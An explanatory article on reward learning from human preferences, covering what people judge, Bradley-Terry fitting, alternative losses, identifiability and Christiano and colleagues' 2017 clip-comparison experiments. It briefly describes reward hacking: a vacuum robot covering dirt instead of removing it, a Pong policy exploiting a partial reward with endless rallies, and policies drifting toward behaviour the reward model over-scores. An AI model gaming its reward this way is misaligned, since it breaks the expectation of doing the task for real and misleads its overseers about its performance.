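# Learning reward functions from human preferences: what people judge and how they express it

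## Two choices in asking for preferences: what is judged and in what form

Learning a reward function from human preferences is a way of training an AI system on people's judgements of its behaviour. It is a form of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system acts, receives a number called a reward, and changes its behaviour to collect more reward. Normally a programmer writes the reward function, the rule that produces this number. In this method, people judge samples of the system's behaviour, and a computer works out a rule that fits their judgements. Researchers developed the method on simulated robots and video games. Most people know its results from chatbots such as ChatGPT, whose makers call it reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

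Anyone who collects human preferences must first decide how much behaviour a person judges at a time and what kind of answer the person may give. In *AI Alignment*, a survey of research on making AI systems act as people intend, Ji, Qiu and colleagues (2023) call the amount of behaviour the *granularity* of a preference and the kind of answer its *category*.

### A robot crosses a room

A wheeled robot has to get from the door of a living room to the window. Its *state* at any moment includes its position, the direction it faces, and where the sofa and the cat are. Each *action*, such as rolling forward or turning left, puts it in a new state. Its *policy* is the rule it uses to choose actions, usually a neural network that takes in the state and outputs a probability for each possible action. A *trajectory* is the full sequence of states and actions in one run, which ends at the window or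 in a collision. A reward function assigns a number to each action in each state, and the *return* is the sum of those numbers over a trajectory. Reinforcement learning looks for the policy with the highest average return.

What the robot learns now depends on the reward function, which is hard to write. If the programmer gives a point only for reaching the window, a robot that starts out moving at random may never get there, and so learn nothing. If the programmer adds a small reward for every step towards the window, the robot drives over the cat's tail when the cat is in the way. A penalty for touching the cat helps if it is large enough, but if it is too large, the robot stays by the door.

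Wirth, Akrour and colleagues (2017) describe problems of this sort in *A Survey of Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods*. One is reward hacking, where a system earns the reward without doing the job. For example, a robot vacuum cleaner that is rewarded once all the dirt is gone, but detects dirt only with a camera, may cover the dirt instead of removing it. Another problem arises in cancer treatment, where a patient's death ought to carry an infinite penalty. Standard algorithms can't handle infinite values, so someone has to choose an arbitrary finite one.

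For some tasks, it isn't even clear how to start writing a reward function. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, give the example of training a robot to scramble an egg, where the reward has to be computed from the robot's sensors alone. Yet most people can recognize a scrambled egg. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on training language models, similarly writes that telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one.

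*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) gives three practical objections to having a person directly assign a numerical reward to each move: the work is enormous, the system has to wait for each number, and people find it hard to give numbers consistently. Christiano and colleagues add that a system may need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience. They therefore use a *reward model*, a function that the computer fits to a limited number of human judgements and that can then give a number to any behaviour, including behaviour no person has watched.

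### The loop

With a reward model in the middle, training goes round in a circle.

1. The robot crosses the room many times under its current policy, and the computer stores the trajectories.
2. The computer picks out pieces of them and asks a person about them. It might show two short films side by side and ask which is better.
3. The computer adjusts the reward model until its numbers agree as well as possible with all the answers so far. For *pairwise choices*, judgements that say which of two items is better, the usual bridge from answers to numbers is a statistical assumption called the Bradley-Terry model.
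4. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm improves the policy, using the reward model's numbers as the reward.

The new policy then produces new behaviour, and people are questioned again because their earlier answers concern the old behaviour. If the robot starts sliding along the wall and nobody has ever judged wall-sliding, the reward model's score for it is only a guess, and training pushes the robot towards behaviour that the model scores too highly. Asking people about the new behaviour exposes these errors. In the system of Christiano and colleagues, people judge films of the behaviour while the policy is still training. Language model developers collect judgements in larger batches. Lambert describes contractors delivering them weekly, and says that developers want the judgements to concern text from the current model or a closely related one.

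A computer can use preferences to learn a reward model, but Wirth and colleagues also describe methods that adjust the policy directly and methods that learn to predict which option wins a comparison without scoring each option separately. A reward model can score a new trajectory without asking a person another question, but its errors pass into the policy.

### How much behaviour one judgement covers

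Wirth and colleagues divide preferences into those between actions, between states and between trajectories, and Ji and colleagues use the same division. An action preference compares two actions in the same state, such as turning left and turning right when the cat is straight ahead. A state preference compares two states, such as standing by the bookcase with a clear view of the window and being stuck behind the sofa. A trajectory preference compares two complete crossings.

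The choice of what is judged affects how the work is divided between the person and the computer. To answer the question about turning left, a person has to foresee how the rest of the crossing will go, but the computer then only has to pick the preferred action in each state. State preferences are a little easier for the person than action preferences, though the person still has to guess what comes next. Complete crossings are easier to judge because anyone can see that one of them woke the cat, but the computer has to work out which moments led to the judgment, a problem known as *credit assignment*.

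Much of the later work uses sizes that this division leaves out. Christiano and colleagues showed people *clips*, stretches of one to two seconds cut from trajectories (papers usually call them segments). *Advances in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Abdelkareem, Shehata and Karray, 2022) points out that clips take less of a person's effort than full trajectories. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes a compromise by Guan and colleagues, who asked about single steps but put many steps from the same run into one batch so that people could see the context. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) treats granularity as a spectrum and extends it past the trajectory, to remarks about a system's behaviour in general rather than any particular run. For example, the owner of a household robot might tell it to put shirts on hangers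 and never fold them.

A language model receives a prompt and writes an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Lambert treats the prompt as the state and the whole answer as a single action, after which the episode ends with one reward. One can also treat each token as an action and the answer as a trajectory. A comparison of two whole answers to one prompt is therefore an action preference under the first description and a trajectory preference under the second. Under either description, both answers start from the same place, so neither has a better starting position. If two robot trajectories start in different places, a person may prefer one merely for its starting position, and Wirth and colleagues knew of no algorithm that could handle that. Christiano and colleagues generally asked people to compare clips that started in different states, and they admit that this makes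 the judgments harder to interpret.

A judgement can also cover only part of an answer. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes annotators, the people paid to give judgements, who assess every intermediate step of a piece of reasoning. A verdict on a step is a *process label*, and a verdict on the final result is an *outcome label*. Annotators can also judge sentences or passages, and *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) extends this to single tokens. The same survey warns that someone has to decide what counts as a step. An argument has no natural unit like the time intervals a computer can use to divide film.

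A person may judge a different unit from the one the reward model scores. In the robot case, a person typically judges a clip, while the reward model scores each action in the clip and adds up the scores. With language models, both units are commonly the whole answer.

### What kind of answer a person gives

In their tutorial *Preference Learning*, Hüllermeier and Fürnkranz (2012) classify the possible answers in a tree, which Ji and colleagues also use. The main division is between *absolute* judgements, which assess one item on its own, and *relative* judgements, which compare items.

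Absolute judgements come in three levels of detail. The tutorial illustrates them with four items, A to D, which could be four routes across the room. In a *binary* judgement, a person likes A and B and dislikes C and D. In a *numeric* judgement, they score the four items 0.9, 0.8, 0.1 and 0.3. In an *ordinal* judgement, they use grades without numbers, giving plus to A and B, zero to D and minus to C. The numeric scores put A slightly ahead of B and D slightly ahead of C. The ordinal grades still separate D from C but not A from B, and the binary judgement only separates A and B from C and D.

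Grades carry only *ordinal* information, which is the order of the items. Numbers can also carry *cardinal* information, which is the size of the differences between items. In practice, the same scale can be treated either way. Lambert's example is a scale from 5 for excellent to 1 for very poor, which is numeric or ordinal depending on how the computer uses the scores. Averaging them assumes that the step from poor to okay is as large as the step from good to excellent, although the annotators were never asked whether it is.

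Relative judgements form either a *total order*, in which every pair has a winner, or a *partial order*, in which some pairs have no winner because the person cannot compare them. Wirth and colleagues trace incomparable pairs to conflicting criteria. If one crossing is quick but startles the cat, and another is slow but doesn't, a person may reasonably decline to choose. Declining is different from declaring a tie. Christiano and colleagues allowed both, recording a tie as an even split between the two clips and discarding pairs that people could not compare. An incomparable pair is also different from a pair the person was never shown. Someone who has made several hundred pairwise choices among thousands of clips has not judged most of the possible pairs.

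Ratings can easily be converted into comparisons. Lambert mentions datasets that pair the highest-rated answer to a prompt with a random lower-rated one. Wirth and colleagues note that ratings cannot be recovered from pairwise choices alone, but they doubt that people can convey the extra information in ratings reliably. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* raises a similar concern: a person who sees one item alone has nothing to compare it with and must keep the scale consistent from memory. Someone who rates twenty clips in a row may well be comparing each with the last. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* still counts such ratings as absolute, and reserves "relative" for feedback in which people explicitly contrast items in one shared context.

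The taxonomy leaves out a common format, in which annotators of language models mark a scale that runs from "A is much better" through "tie" to "B is much better". The mark is a single number, like a rating, but it compares two answers and shows how strongly the annotator prefers one, which neither kind of order can express.

In principle, any kind of answer can be used to judge a piece of behaviour of any size. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025), for example, includes both a rating from 1 to 10 and a comparison with the answers better, worse and equal, and either can apply to the same stretch of behaviour. The first four rows of the grid below use the robot as an example, and the rest use a language model.

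| What the person judges | Absolute: binary | Absolute: numeric | Absolute: ordinal | Relative: total order | Relative: partial order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action | Is turning left here all right? | How good is turning left here, from 0 to 100? | Is turning left here good, fair or poor? | Rank left, right and stop, with no ties. | Left or right, or can't you compare them? |
| State | Is this a good spot for the robot? | Score this spot from 0 to 100. | Is this spot good, fair or poor? | Rank these three spots. | Which spot is better, or can't you compare them? |
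| Clip | Do you like these two seconds? | Score these two seconds from 0 to 100. | Is the driving here smooth, uneven or jerky? | Rank these three clips. | Which clip is better, or can't you compare them? |
| Trajectory | Did the robot cross the room properly? | Score the whole crossing from 0 to 100. | Was the crossing good, fair or poor? | Rank these three crossings. | Which crossing is better, or can't you compare them? |
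| Reasoning step | Is this line of the solution correct? | How useful is this line, from 0 to 100? | Is this line helpful, harmless or harmful? | Rank these three possible next lines. | Which next line is better, or can't you compare them? |
| Passage | Is this paragraph accurate? | Score this paragraph's clarity from 0 to 100. | Is this paragraph clear, passable or confusing? | Rank these three versions of the paragraph. | Which version is better, or can't you compare them? |
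| Whole answer | Thumbs up or thumbs down? | Score this answer from 0 to 100. | Is this answer excellent, acceptable or poor? | Rank these four answers. | Which answer is better, or can't you compare them? |

Some combinations of what is judged and in what form are more common than others. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, comparisons mostly concern clips, while binary verdicts are used both for single actions and for whether a whole task succeeded. Lambert writes that language models are commonly trained on relative judgements of whole answers, with ratings kept as supplementary data, if at all.

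### Ranking items and ranking options

Comparisons also differ in whether the items compared stand on their own. In their short article *Preference Learning*, Fürnkranz and Hüllermeier distinguish object preferences from label preferences. *Object preferences* rank items that stand on their own, such as web pages found by a search engine. *Label preferences* rank the options for a particular case, and the ranking may change with the case. For example, each voter may rank the politicians in an election differently.

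Wirth and colleagues carry this over to reinforcement learning by treating states as objects and actions as labels. One can line up all the positions in the living room from best to worst. "Turn left" has no place in any line until somebody says where the robot is standing. (Ji and colleagues attach the two names the other way round, so anyone who reads both surveys should go by the examples.)

The difference limits what the computer can learn. If people say that turning left is better than turning right beside the sofa, and that moving forward is better than stopping at the door, neither answer helps to decide whether the robot is better off beside the sofa or at the door. Wirth and colleagues encounter this problem with action preferences that concern only immediate effects. Each preference applies only to its own state, so the algorithm cannot trade one state against another.

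Much the same is true of comparisons between language model answers. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey with the same title as Lambert's book, gives a real example. Asked who the South African president is, one model replied "Jacob Zuma", and another named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that its information might be out of date. The person preferred the second reply. That preference is between answers to the same question, and it would be odd to compare the reply about Ramaphosa with an answer to an unrelated request, such as a good soup recipe.

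A ballot lists fixed options, but each prompt brings new answers, so the reward model must take both the prompt and the answer as input. *Advances in Machine Learning for the Behavioral Sciences* (2019) uses the term *dyad ranking* for problems where the learner has a description of both the case and the options, and describes it as the most general kind of ranking. Such a reward model can score any answer to any prompt, but comparisons made within single prompts do not determine how an answer to one prompt should score against an answer to another.

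## Fitting a reward function to pairwise choices

The Bradley-Terry model assumes that each clip has a hidden score and that people tend to pick the clip with the higher score, but pick the lower-scoring one more often when the scores are close. The computer then searches for the scores that make the recorded choices most probable.

### From scores to choice probabilities

In 1927 the psychologist Louis Thurstone described a choice as a comparison of two noisy impressions. As Hamilton, Tawn and Firth explain in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (2023), a person perceives each item's true score plus a random error, and picks the item with the higher perceived score. If A's true score is 2 and B's is 1, the person picks B only when B's error exceeds A's by more than 1. How often that happens depends on the distribution of the errors.

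Thurstone assumed normally distributed errors. Suppose instead that the errors follow a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided curve with a longer tail on the high side. The difference between two such errors follows a logistic distribution, and the chance of choosing A becomes

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

This is the Bradley-Terry model. The right-hand side is the *sigmoid* of the score difference. It equals one half when the scores are equal and approaches 1 as A's score rises further above B's. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) derives the same formula by treating the two rewards as random variables whose difference follows a logistic distribution centred on the score difference. Ernst Zermelo used the model for chess in 1928, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952.

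Hamilton and colleagues show that the Bradley-Terry model also follows, without any assumption about errors, from the rule that odds multiply along every chain of items. For example, if people prefer A to B at odds of 2 to 1, and B to C at 3 to 1, they must prefer A to C at 6 to 1.

A clip's score is its *partial return*, the sum of the rewards for its steps. Christiano and colleagues don't discount later steps, so they implicitly assume that the person doesn't care when something happens in the clip. If one clip's rewards sum to 2 and the other's to 1, the model's probability that the person prefers the first clip is 1 / (1 + e^−1), or about 0.73.

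### The loss and one training step

The computer measures its error with the *cross-entropy loss*, which for one choice is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the clip the person chose. The loss is −ln 0.73 = 0.31 if the person picks the first clip and −ln 0.27 = 1.31 if they pick the second. Minimising the total loss over all the choices gives the scores that make the whole set of choices most probable. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, points out that this is ordinary logistic regression applied to differences in reward.

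To reduce the loss, the computer needs its *gradient*, which tells it how the loss changes as the scores change. Write d for the chosen clip's score minus the rejected clip's score. Then

loss = −ln sigmoid(d)

gradient with respect to d = −(1 − sigmoid(d))

The quantity in brackets is the probability the model gave to the person choosing the rejected clip. So one training step raises the chosen clip's score and lowers the rejected clip's, with larger changes when that probability was higher.

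Suppose a toy reward model stores a separate reward for each step, and each clip has two steps. The rewards in the two clips again sum to 2 and 1, and the person picks the second clip. With a step size of 0.1, the computer adds 0.073 to both rewards in the second clip and subtracts 0.073 from both rewards in the first. The model's probability for the first clip falls from 0.73 to 0.67. If the person had picked the first clip, each reward would have changed by only 0.027, and the probability would have risen to 0.75. All the rewards in a clip change by the same amount, including those for steps that had nothing to do with the person's choice. A real reward model is a neural network with shared weights, so the update also changes the rewards of similar steps in other clips.

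The gradient for a pair scales with a factor that is one half when the scores are tied, approaches 1 when the model confidently ranks the pair the wrong way round, and approaches 0 when the model is confident and correct. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) notes that the gradient vanishes in this last case, but its description of the gradient as largest for pairs with similar scores isn't quite right.

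If many people judge the same pair, fitting brings the model's probability to the observed share of choices. When 73% choose the first clip, the gap between the two rewards settles at 1, but when everyone chooses it, the gap grows without limit. Hamilton and colleagues give the general condition for finite scores, which is that however the items are divided into two groups, each group must contain an item that has beaten something in the other. Comparisons in which most clips are judged only once won't meet this condition. Using the same weights to compute every clip's reward helps, because the reward then also depends on judgements of similar clips. Christiano and colleagues also penalise large weights, and tune the penalty so that the loss on choices held back from training stays between 1.1 and 1.5 times the training loss.

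Christiano and colleagues also assume that 10% of answers are coin flips. Under the plain formula, a person almost never picks a clip that scores far lower, but real people sometimes press the wrong key or look away, however obvious the answer. With this adjustment, the probability in the example becomes 0.9 × 0.73 + 0.1 × 0.5, or 0.71. The change is much bigger when the scores are far apart. If someone picks a clip that the model scores 10 points lower, the plain loss is 10 and the push is almost at full strength. With the adjustment, the loss is 3 and the push almost disappears, because the formula treats the answer as a probable slip. This protects the reward model from careless answers, but it also slows the correction when the 10-point gap was the model's error.

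### Other losses

Researchers have tried several other ways of penalising a wrong prediction. The table gives the seven that Wirth and colleagues list, with the penalty each assigns when the preferred item scores 1 point higher (d = 1) or 1 point lower (d = −1) than the other. For rules that produce a probability, the penalty is the negative logarithm of that probability. The numbers assume m = 1, σ = 1, n = 100 and a largest ε of 2.

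| Loss | Rule | Penalty at d = 1 | Penalty at d = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid (Bradley-Terry) | Probability 1 / (1 + e^(−m × d)), where m sets the steepness | 0.31 | 1.31 |
| Cumulative normal (Thurstone) | Probability that a normal error, with spread √2 × σ, is below d | 0.27 | 1.43 |
| Ranking SVM | 1 − d, or zero if that is negative | 0 | 2 |
| IRL | −d if d is positive, otherwise −2d | −1 | 2 |
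| 0/1 | 1 if the order is wrong, otherwise 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Combined | Probability made of (n − 1)/n parts "is the order right?" and 1/n parts sigmoid, for n preferences | 0.003 | 5.9 |
| Integrated piecewise | Probability that rises in a straight line from 0 at −ε to 1 at ε, averaged over many values of ε | 0.08 | 2.57 |

Thurstone's model and Bradley-Terry usually give very similar fits, according to Hamilton and colleagues. They differ on pairs whose scores are far apart, because Thurstone's normal distribution has thinner tails than Bradley-Terry's logistic distribution. When a person picks an item that scores 10 points lower, the loss is 10 under Bradley-Terry and about 28 under Thurstone's model, so one careless answer adds nearly three times as much to the loss under Thurstone's model.

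The ranking SVM, named after the support vector machine classifier, differs more from Bradley-Terry. It requires only that the preferred item score at least 1 point higher than the other. If people judge the same pair many times and 60% pick A, Bradley-Terry gives a gap of 0.41, and if 99% pick A, it gives a gap of 4.6. The ranking SVM gives a gap of 1 in both cases, so it preserves the order but loses the information in the percentages.

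The IRL loss is named after inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from demonstrations. It keeps falling as the score gap in a correctly ranked pair widens, so an algorithm can reduce it by widening the gaps in easy pairs while neglecting hard ones. Wirth and colleagues explain that sigmoid-shaped probabilities avoid this problem because they level off. The 0/1 loss also levels off, but it treats near misses and gross errors alike, and it is hard to minimise because a small change in the scores usually leaves it unchanged.

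### What the choices leave undetermined

Even unlimited data can't determine every feature of the reward. For example, adding 5 to the reward of every step raises the sums for two 25-step clips by 125 each, so their difference and the predicted choice stay the same. If one clip has 25 steps and the other 20, the difference shifts by 25 and the prediction changes. Comparisons between clips of unequal length therefore carry information about the added constant, provided that people judge clips by adding up rewards, so that a longer stretch of pleasant driving beats a shorter one.

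The constant added to each step's reward matters whenever a run can end early. If each step earns slightly more than zero, a robot whose run ends at the window may do best to keep away from it. If each step earns slightly less than zero, the robot hurries to the window. Christiano and colleagues shift and rescale the learned rewards to have an average of zero and a fixed spread. The programmer chooses this convention, and it is not based on what people want.

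People compare language model answers to the same prompt, so any part of the reward that depends only on the prompt cancels out. A reward model could add 50 points to every answer to a prompt about soup and fit the data equally well. This doesn't affect which answer to a given prompt scores highest, but it is a problem for anyone who discards all answers below a fixed score.

The scale of the rewards comes from the assumed noise. In the table, doubling every score and halving m leaves every probability unchanged. With m set to 1, a 1-point lead means odds of 2.7 to 1, whatever is being judged. Two annotators with identical tastes will therefore produce different scales if one is more careful. Developers must account for this when they combine a learned reward with a quantity that has its own units, such as a robot's energy use.

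Choices made without error may not show how much better one outcome is than another. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) gives an example with a safe action worth 0 and a gamble that has an even chance of winning some amount or losing 10. A person who never errs prefers a win to the safe result and the safe result to a loss, whether the win is worth 5 or 50, but of these two prizes only 50 makes the gamble worth taking. If people sometimes chose wrongly, the frequency of their mistakes would reveal the difference, because they would make more of them when the prize was smaller. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) make the same distinction more generally in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, where noisy comparisons carry cardinal information and noiseless comparisons of behaviour reveal order.

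In practice there may be too little noise to help. Under Bradley-Terry, people would pick the safe result over a win worth 8 about once in 3,000 tries, and over a win worth 12 about once in 160,000. The gamble is worth taking when the win is worth 12 but not when it is worth 8, and no realistic annotation budget would cover enough comparisons to tell the two cases apart.

The order of people's preferences can sometimes reveal more about the sizes of rewards than this example suggests, because a clip's score is the sum of its steps' rewards. If people prefer two fair steps to one excellent step and one poor one, the gap between fair and poor must be larger than the gap between excellent and fair. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (2024) assumes that people judge a clip by its rewards plus the value of the state in which it ends. It proves that a complete set of such preferences determines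 the reward up to a constant shift and a positive rescaling.

Some ambiguity in the reward function is harmless. Skalse and colleagues group together all the reward functions that would produce the same data, and ask whether every function in the group leads to the same result in the intended use. For example, an unknown positive scale doesn't matter if the goal is only to find the best policy. They also discuss *potential shaping*, which adds reward when a robot enters a promising state and subtracts the same amount when it leaves (with an allowance for discounting). Shaping never changes which policy is best, but it can change which clip scores higher, since one clip may end in a more promising state than another. Comparisons between clips therefore provide some information that isn't needed to find the best policy.

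### When the assumptions fail

Everything so far assumes that each item has one score. If that is true, and the errors are independent and follow the same distribution for every item, then choices must satisfy *strong stochastic transitivity*. For example, if people pick A over B 70% of the time and B over C 80% of the time, they must pick A over C at least 80% of the time. Bradley-Terry is stricter and requires about 90%.

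*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) tested the weaker condition on choices made by language models, including GPT-OSS 20B's answers to moral dilemmas, and rejected it in nearly all cases. This result matters to developers who use language models as judges, but it doesn't show how badly people violate the condition.

*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), a survey, says that people do have circular preferences because different features matter in different comparisons. Someone might prefer route A to B for its speed, B to C for its smoothness, and C to A because C avoids the cat. If they make each of these choices two times out of three, the best Bradley-Terry fit gives all three routes the same score and predicts a 50% chance of choosing either route in each comparison.

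A model can represent such a circle if it doesn't reduce each answer to a single score. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) describes the General Preference Model, which gives each answer a list of numbers and computes a preference from two lists, so that swapping the answers reverses the sign. But standard reinforcement learning needs one number per piece of behaviour. The survey mentions an alternative that treats training as a game between two players, each trying to produce the preferred answer.

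People also disagree with one another. Suppose 60 annotators firmly prefer a short answer and 40 firmly prefer a long one. A Bradley-Terry model represents this as a reward gap of 0.41 that all 100 share but judge with noise. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues found that most disagreements in the datasets they examined came from factors such as vague tasks and differences in response style, which simple noise does not describe. Pairwise choices alone can't always reveal groups with different preferences. The survey reports a proof that identifying these groups requires rankings of three or more answers.

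Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, in *Position*, go further and question whether the score exists before a person is asked to choose. They cite sixty years of behavioural research in which people answered questions without holding an opinion, or formed one from cues in the question. If the same happens in pairwise choices, better statistics won't recover a preference that didn't exist. The paper argues for checking the measurements and does not offer an alternative formula.

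The last assumption is that errors depend only on the gap between two scores. If two crossings are identical except that the robot gently bumps the sofa in one, nearly everyone will prefer the one without the bump. If two crossings have the same small gap in score but differ in route, speed and distance from the cat, people will surely split more evenly, yet the model predicts the same split for both pairs.

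Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar prove in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) that when the data don't fit the Bradley-Terry model, the computer learns the closest available Bradley-Terry model, giving more weight to pairs that appear more often. The choice of which pairs to show people can therefore change the learned reward. In a simulation with 131,072 comparisons, the average error in the predicted probabilities was 0.028 when the data fitted Bradley-Terry and 0.066 when they didn't. More data brought the scores closer to the best Bradley-Terry fit in both cases, but couldn't remove the error that came from using the wrong model.

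They also find that the model is right when the preferred and rejected answers to each prompt are drawn independently from two separate sources. Creating a good answer by editing a bad one breaks this condition.

Developers still use Bradley-Terry despite these problems. Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, calls it a useful approximation that often works well, and *From Approximation to Emergence* attributes its usefulness to its simple loss. That seems a fair defence for picking the better of two ordinary answers, but it is weaker for uses that depend on the exact difference in reward.

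### Near-certain preferences

The size of the reward gap between two options is hardest to learn when people almost always agree on which is better. *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment* (Xu and Kankanhalli, 2024) examines a model that has learned how A and B each compare with C and must predict how A compares with B. The odds of choosing A over B are the odds of A over C multiplied by the odds of C over B, so a small change in a probability near 0 or 1 can change the prediction a lot.

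In an example from Xu and Kankanhalli, people prefer A to C 99% of the time and B to C 98% of the time. Two training runs learn slightly different values for the first preference, 99.99% (odds of 9,999 to 1) and 98.01% (about 49 to 1). The first model then predicts that people prefer A to B with probability 0.995, and the second predicts 0.50. (The paper prints 0.96 for the first, but its formula gives 0.995.) Near the original values, a small change in the probability of preferring A to C changes the prediction by about 22 times as much. Xu and Kankanhalli prove that some version of this problem affects every smooth model in which choices depend only on score differences, so switching to Thurstone's normal errors wouldn't fix it.

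Xu and Kankanhalli also looked for the effect in a language model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They trained it on invented preferences among dogs, cats and birds using direct preference optimisation, which trains a language model on choices without a separate reward model. They held one preference at 99% and varied another from 0 to 100% in steps of five points. The trained model's preference on the pair it had never seen sometimes swung from near 0 to near 100% after a modest change in the data. However, some large swings occurred where the theory did not predict them, which they tentatively attribute to existing biases in the language model and difficulties in training. The experiment therefore confirms that predictions can be unstable, but it does not confirm the formula in detail.

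They suggest either accepting the instability, perhaps for a model that only has to suppress unsafe behaviour in a narrow area, or making the strongest preferences less extreme. Rankings of three or more items would also reduce the instability, but cost more to collect. They say the analysis no longer applies if people's preferences are cyclic, as when they prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

A simpler remedy is to ask people to compare A and B directly. Both beat C so easily that comparisons with C reveal little about which is better, much as two chess grandmasters' records against beginners would. Simulations by Pukdee and colleagues provide some support for this. When the rejected answers were very easy to spot, the comparisons were poorly connected, meaning that they carried little information about some of the differences the model had to estimate. Poor connection consistently went with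 poor accuracy.

Large gaps have an advantage too, since a moderate error is less likely to reverse the order. In a test on real data, Pukdee and colleagues trained separate reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of several datasets and tried them on general requests from the UltraFeedback dataset. Pairs from HH-RLHF, which they describe as emphasising safety, had larger average gaps than pairs from SHP (10.8 against 8.8) but were much less well connected to the test questions. The model trained on SHP ordered 78% of the test pairs correctly, and the one trained on HH-RLHF 74%. The model trained on UltraFeedback's own training pairs, which had both large gaps and fairly good connection, ordered 82% correctly.

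## Comparing short clips of behaviour

In 2017 Christiano and colleagues fitted a reward model to people's choices between video clips one or two seconds long. The earlier systems they built on had people compare whole trajectories. The new experiments used about a hundred times as many comparisons but took less than ten times as much human time. The tasks were also much harder, with video games and simulated robots that had dozens of degrees of freedom, compared with four in the earlier work.

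### Three processes at once

Christiano and colleagues' system trains the policy, collects answers and fits the reward model at the same time, so the policy keeps training while a contractor decides. The drawback is that the reward keeps changing while the policy is being trained to maximise it, so they chose reinforcement learning algorithms that had already worked with changing rewards.

The contractors got a sentence or two about each task and a short guide to good and bad behaviour. For the robot called Hopper, they first checked whether its middle moved to the right, and used height to break ties. Before judging an Atari game, they had to play it for five minutes, because a short clip makes little sense to someone who has never seen the game. They had to judge only what they saw happen. A clip that showed the player dying counted as bad play, but one that began just after the death counted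 as average. Following this rule means judging a clip as the formula assumes, by adding up what happens within it. The contractors answered with the four arrow keys, which stood for left, right, tie and "can't tell".

The reward model is an ensemble of three networks, each trained on its own random resample of the answers. It normalises each network's output before averaging the three, so that a network with large outputs doesn't dominate.

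The ensemble also helps to choose the questions. The computer draws ten times as many pairs of clips as it needs, predicts the winner of each pair with every network, and shows people the pairs on which the predictions differ most. A pair is worth asking about if the three networks predict chances of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 that the left clip will win, but probably not if they all predict 0.7.

On the robot tasks, a quarter of the comparisons used clips from an untrained policy moving at random. Requests for comparisons then became less frequent, and the rate had halved by two million steps into training.

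Christiano and colleagues also had to remove clues about the task from the simulator. In the standard version of some robot tasks, a run ends when the robot falls over, which gives the agent a hint that falling matters. They removed these endings and blacked out the score on the Atari screen.

### Results on robots and games

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* tested its method on eight simulated robot tasks and seven Atari games. The researchers knew the true reward for each task and used it to measure how well the policy did, but hid it from the learner. Knowing the true reward also let them replace the person comparing clips with a program that always picks the clip with the higher true reward. The program's answers are called synthetic labels.

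Robots trained with 700 labels performed nearly as well as those trained by ordinary reinforcement learning on the true reward. Human labels ranged from half as efficient as synthetic ones to equally efficient, depending on the task. The exception was the Ant task, where human labels were clearly better, apparently because the instructions told contractors to prefer a robot that was standing upright. With 1,400 synthetic labels, the system did slightly better than training on the true reward. Christiano and colleagues suggest that the learned reward is easier to learn from because it gives credit to behaviour that usually leads to reward.

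The Atari games were harder. Contractors gave 5,500 labels per game, covering about five hours of footage out of more than 900 hours of play. On BeamRider and Pong, 3,300 synthetic labels were enough to match or come close to ordinary reinforcement learning. On Seaquest and Qbert, agents trained on synthetic labels eventually reached a similar level. On Breakout and SpaceInvaders they never did, though they still improved a lot, scoring 20 on Breakout, or 50 with enough labels.

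On Atari games, policies trained on human labels performed about as well as those trained on synthetic labels or slightly worse, with two exceptions. On Qbert, the policy trained on human labels never got past the first level, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing. On Enduro, a racing game, the policy trained on human labels beat the baseline algorithm trained on the true score. A policy that drives at random rarely overtakes another car, so it rarely scores, but people rewarded it for getting closer to the car in front.

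The most famous result is a backflip, for which no reward function existed. The Hopper robot learned to flip, land upright and repeat from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour. Another robot learned to run on one leg from 800 comparisons, and the Enduro player learned to stay level with other cars from about 1,300.

Each result from human feedback on the standard tasks comes from a single run, and the researchers themselves judged the clips for two of the robot tasks and all the new behaviours. They knew what feedback would help the system, so someone less familiar with it might need more than an hour to teach a backflip. The labels were still cheap. The researchers estimated that 5,000 labels cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with $25 for the computing.

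### Removing one part at a time

Christiano and colleagues changed parts of the system one at a time, using synthetic labels, to find out which parts mattered. They discuss four of the six changes. For the other two, using one network instead of three and dropping the penalty on large weights, they only plot the results.

When all the comparisons came from the beginning of training, the results were poor. The reward model learned only part of the true reward, and the policy maximized that part in strange ways. In Pong, the policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, and played endless rallies that repeated the same sequence of shots. The method therefore needs people to compare clips of the policy's new behaviour as it appears.

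Choosing pairs by how much the networks disagreed was less clearly useful, and on some tasks it did worse than choosing pairs at random. Christiano and colleagues call this method a crude approximation and say that ideally they would estimate how much the networks would learn from each answer.

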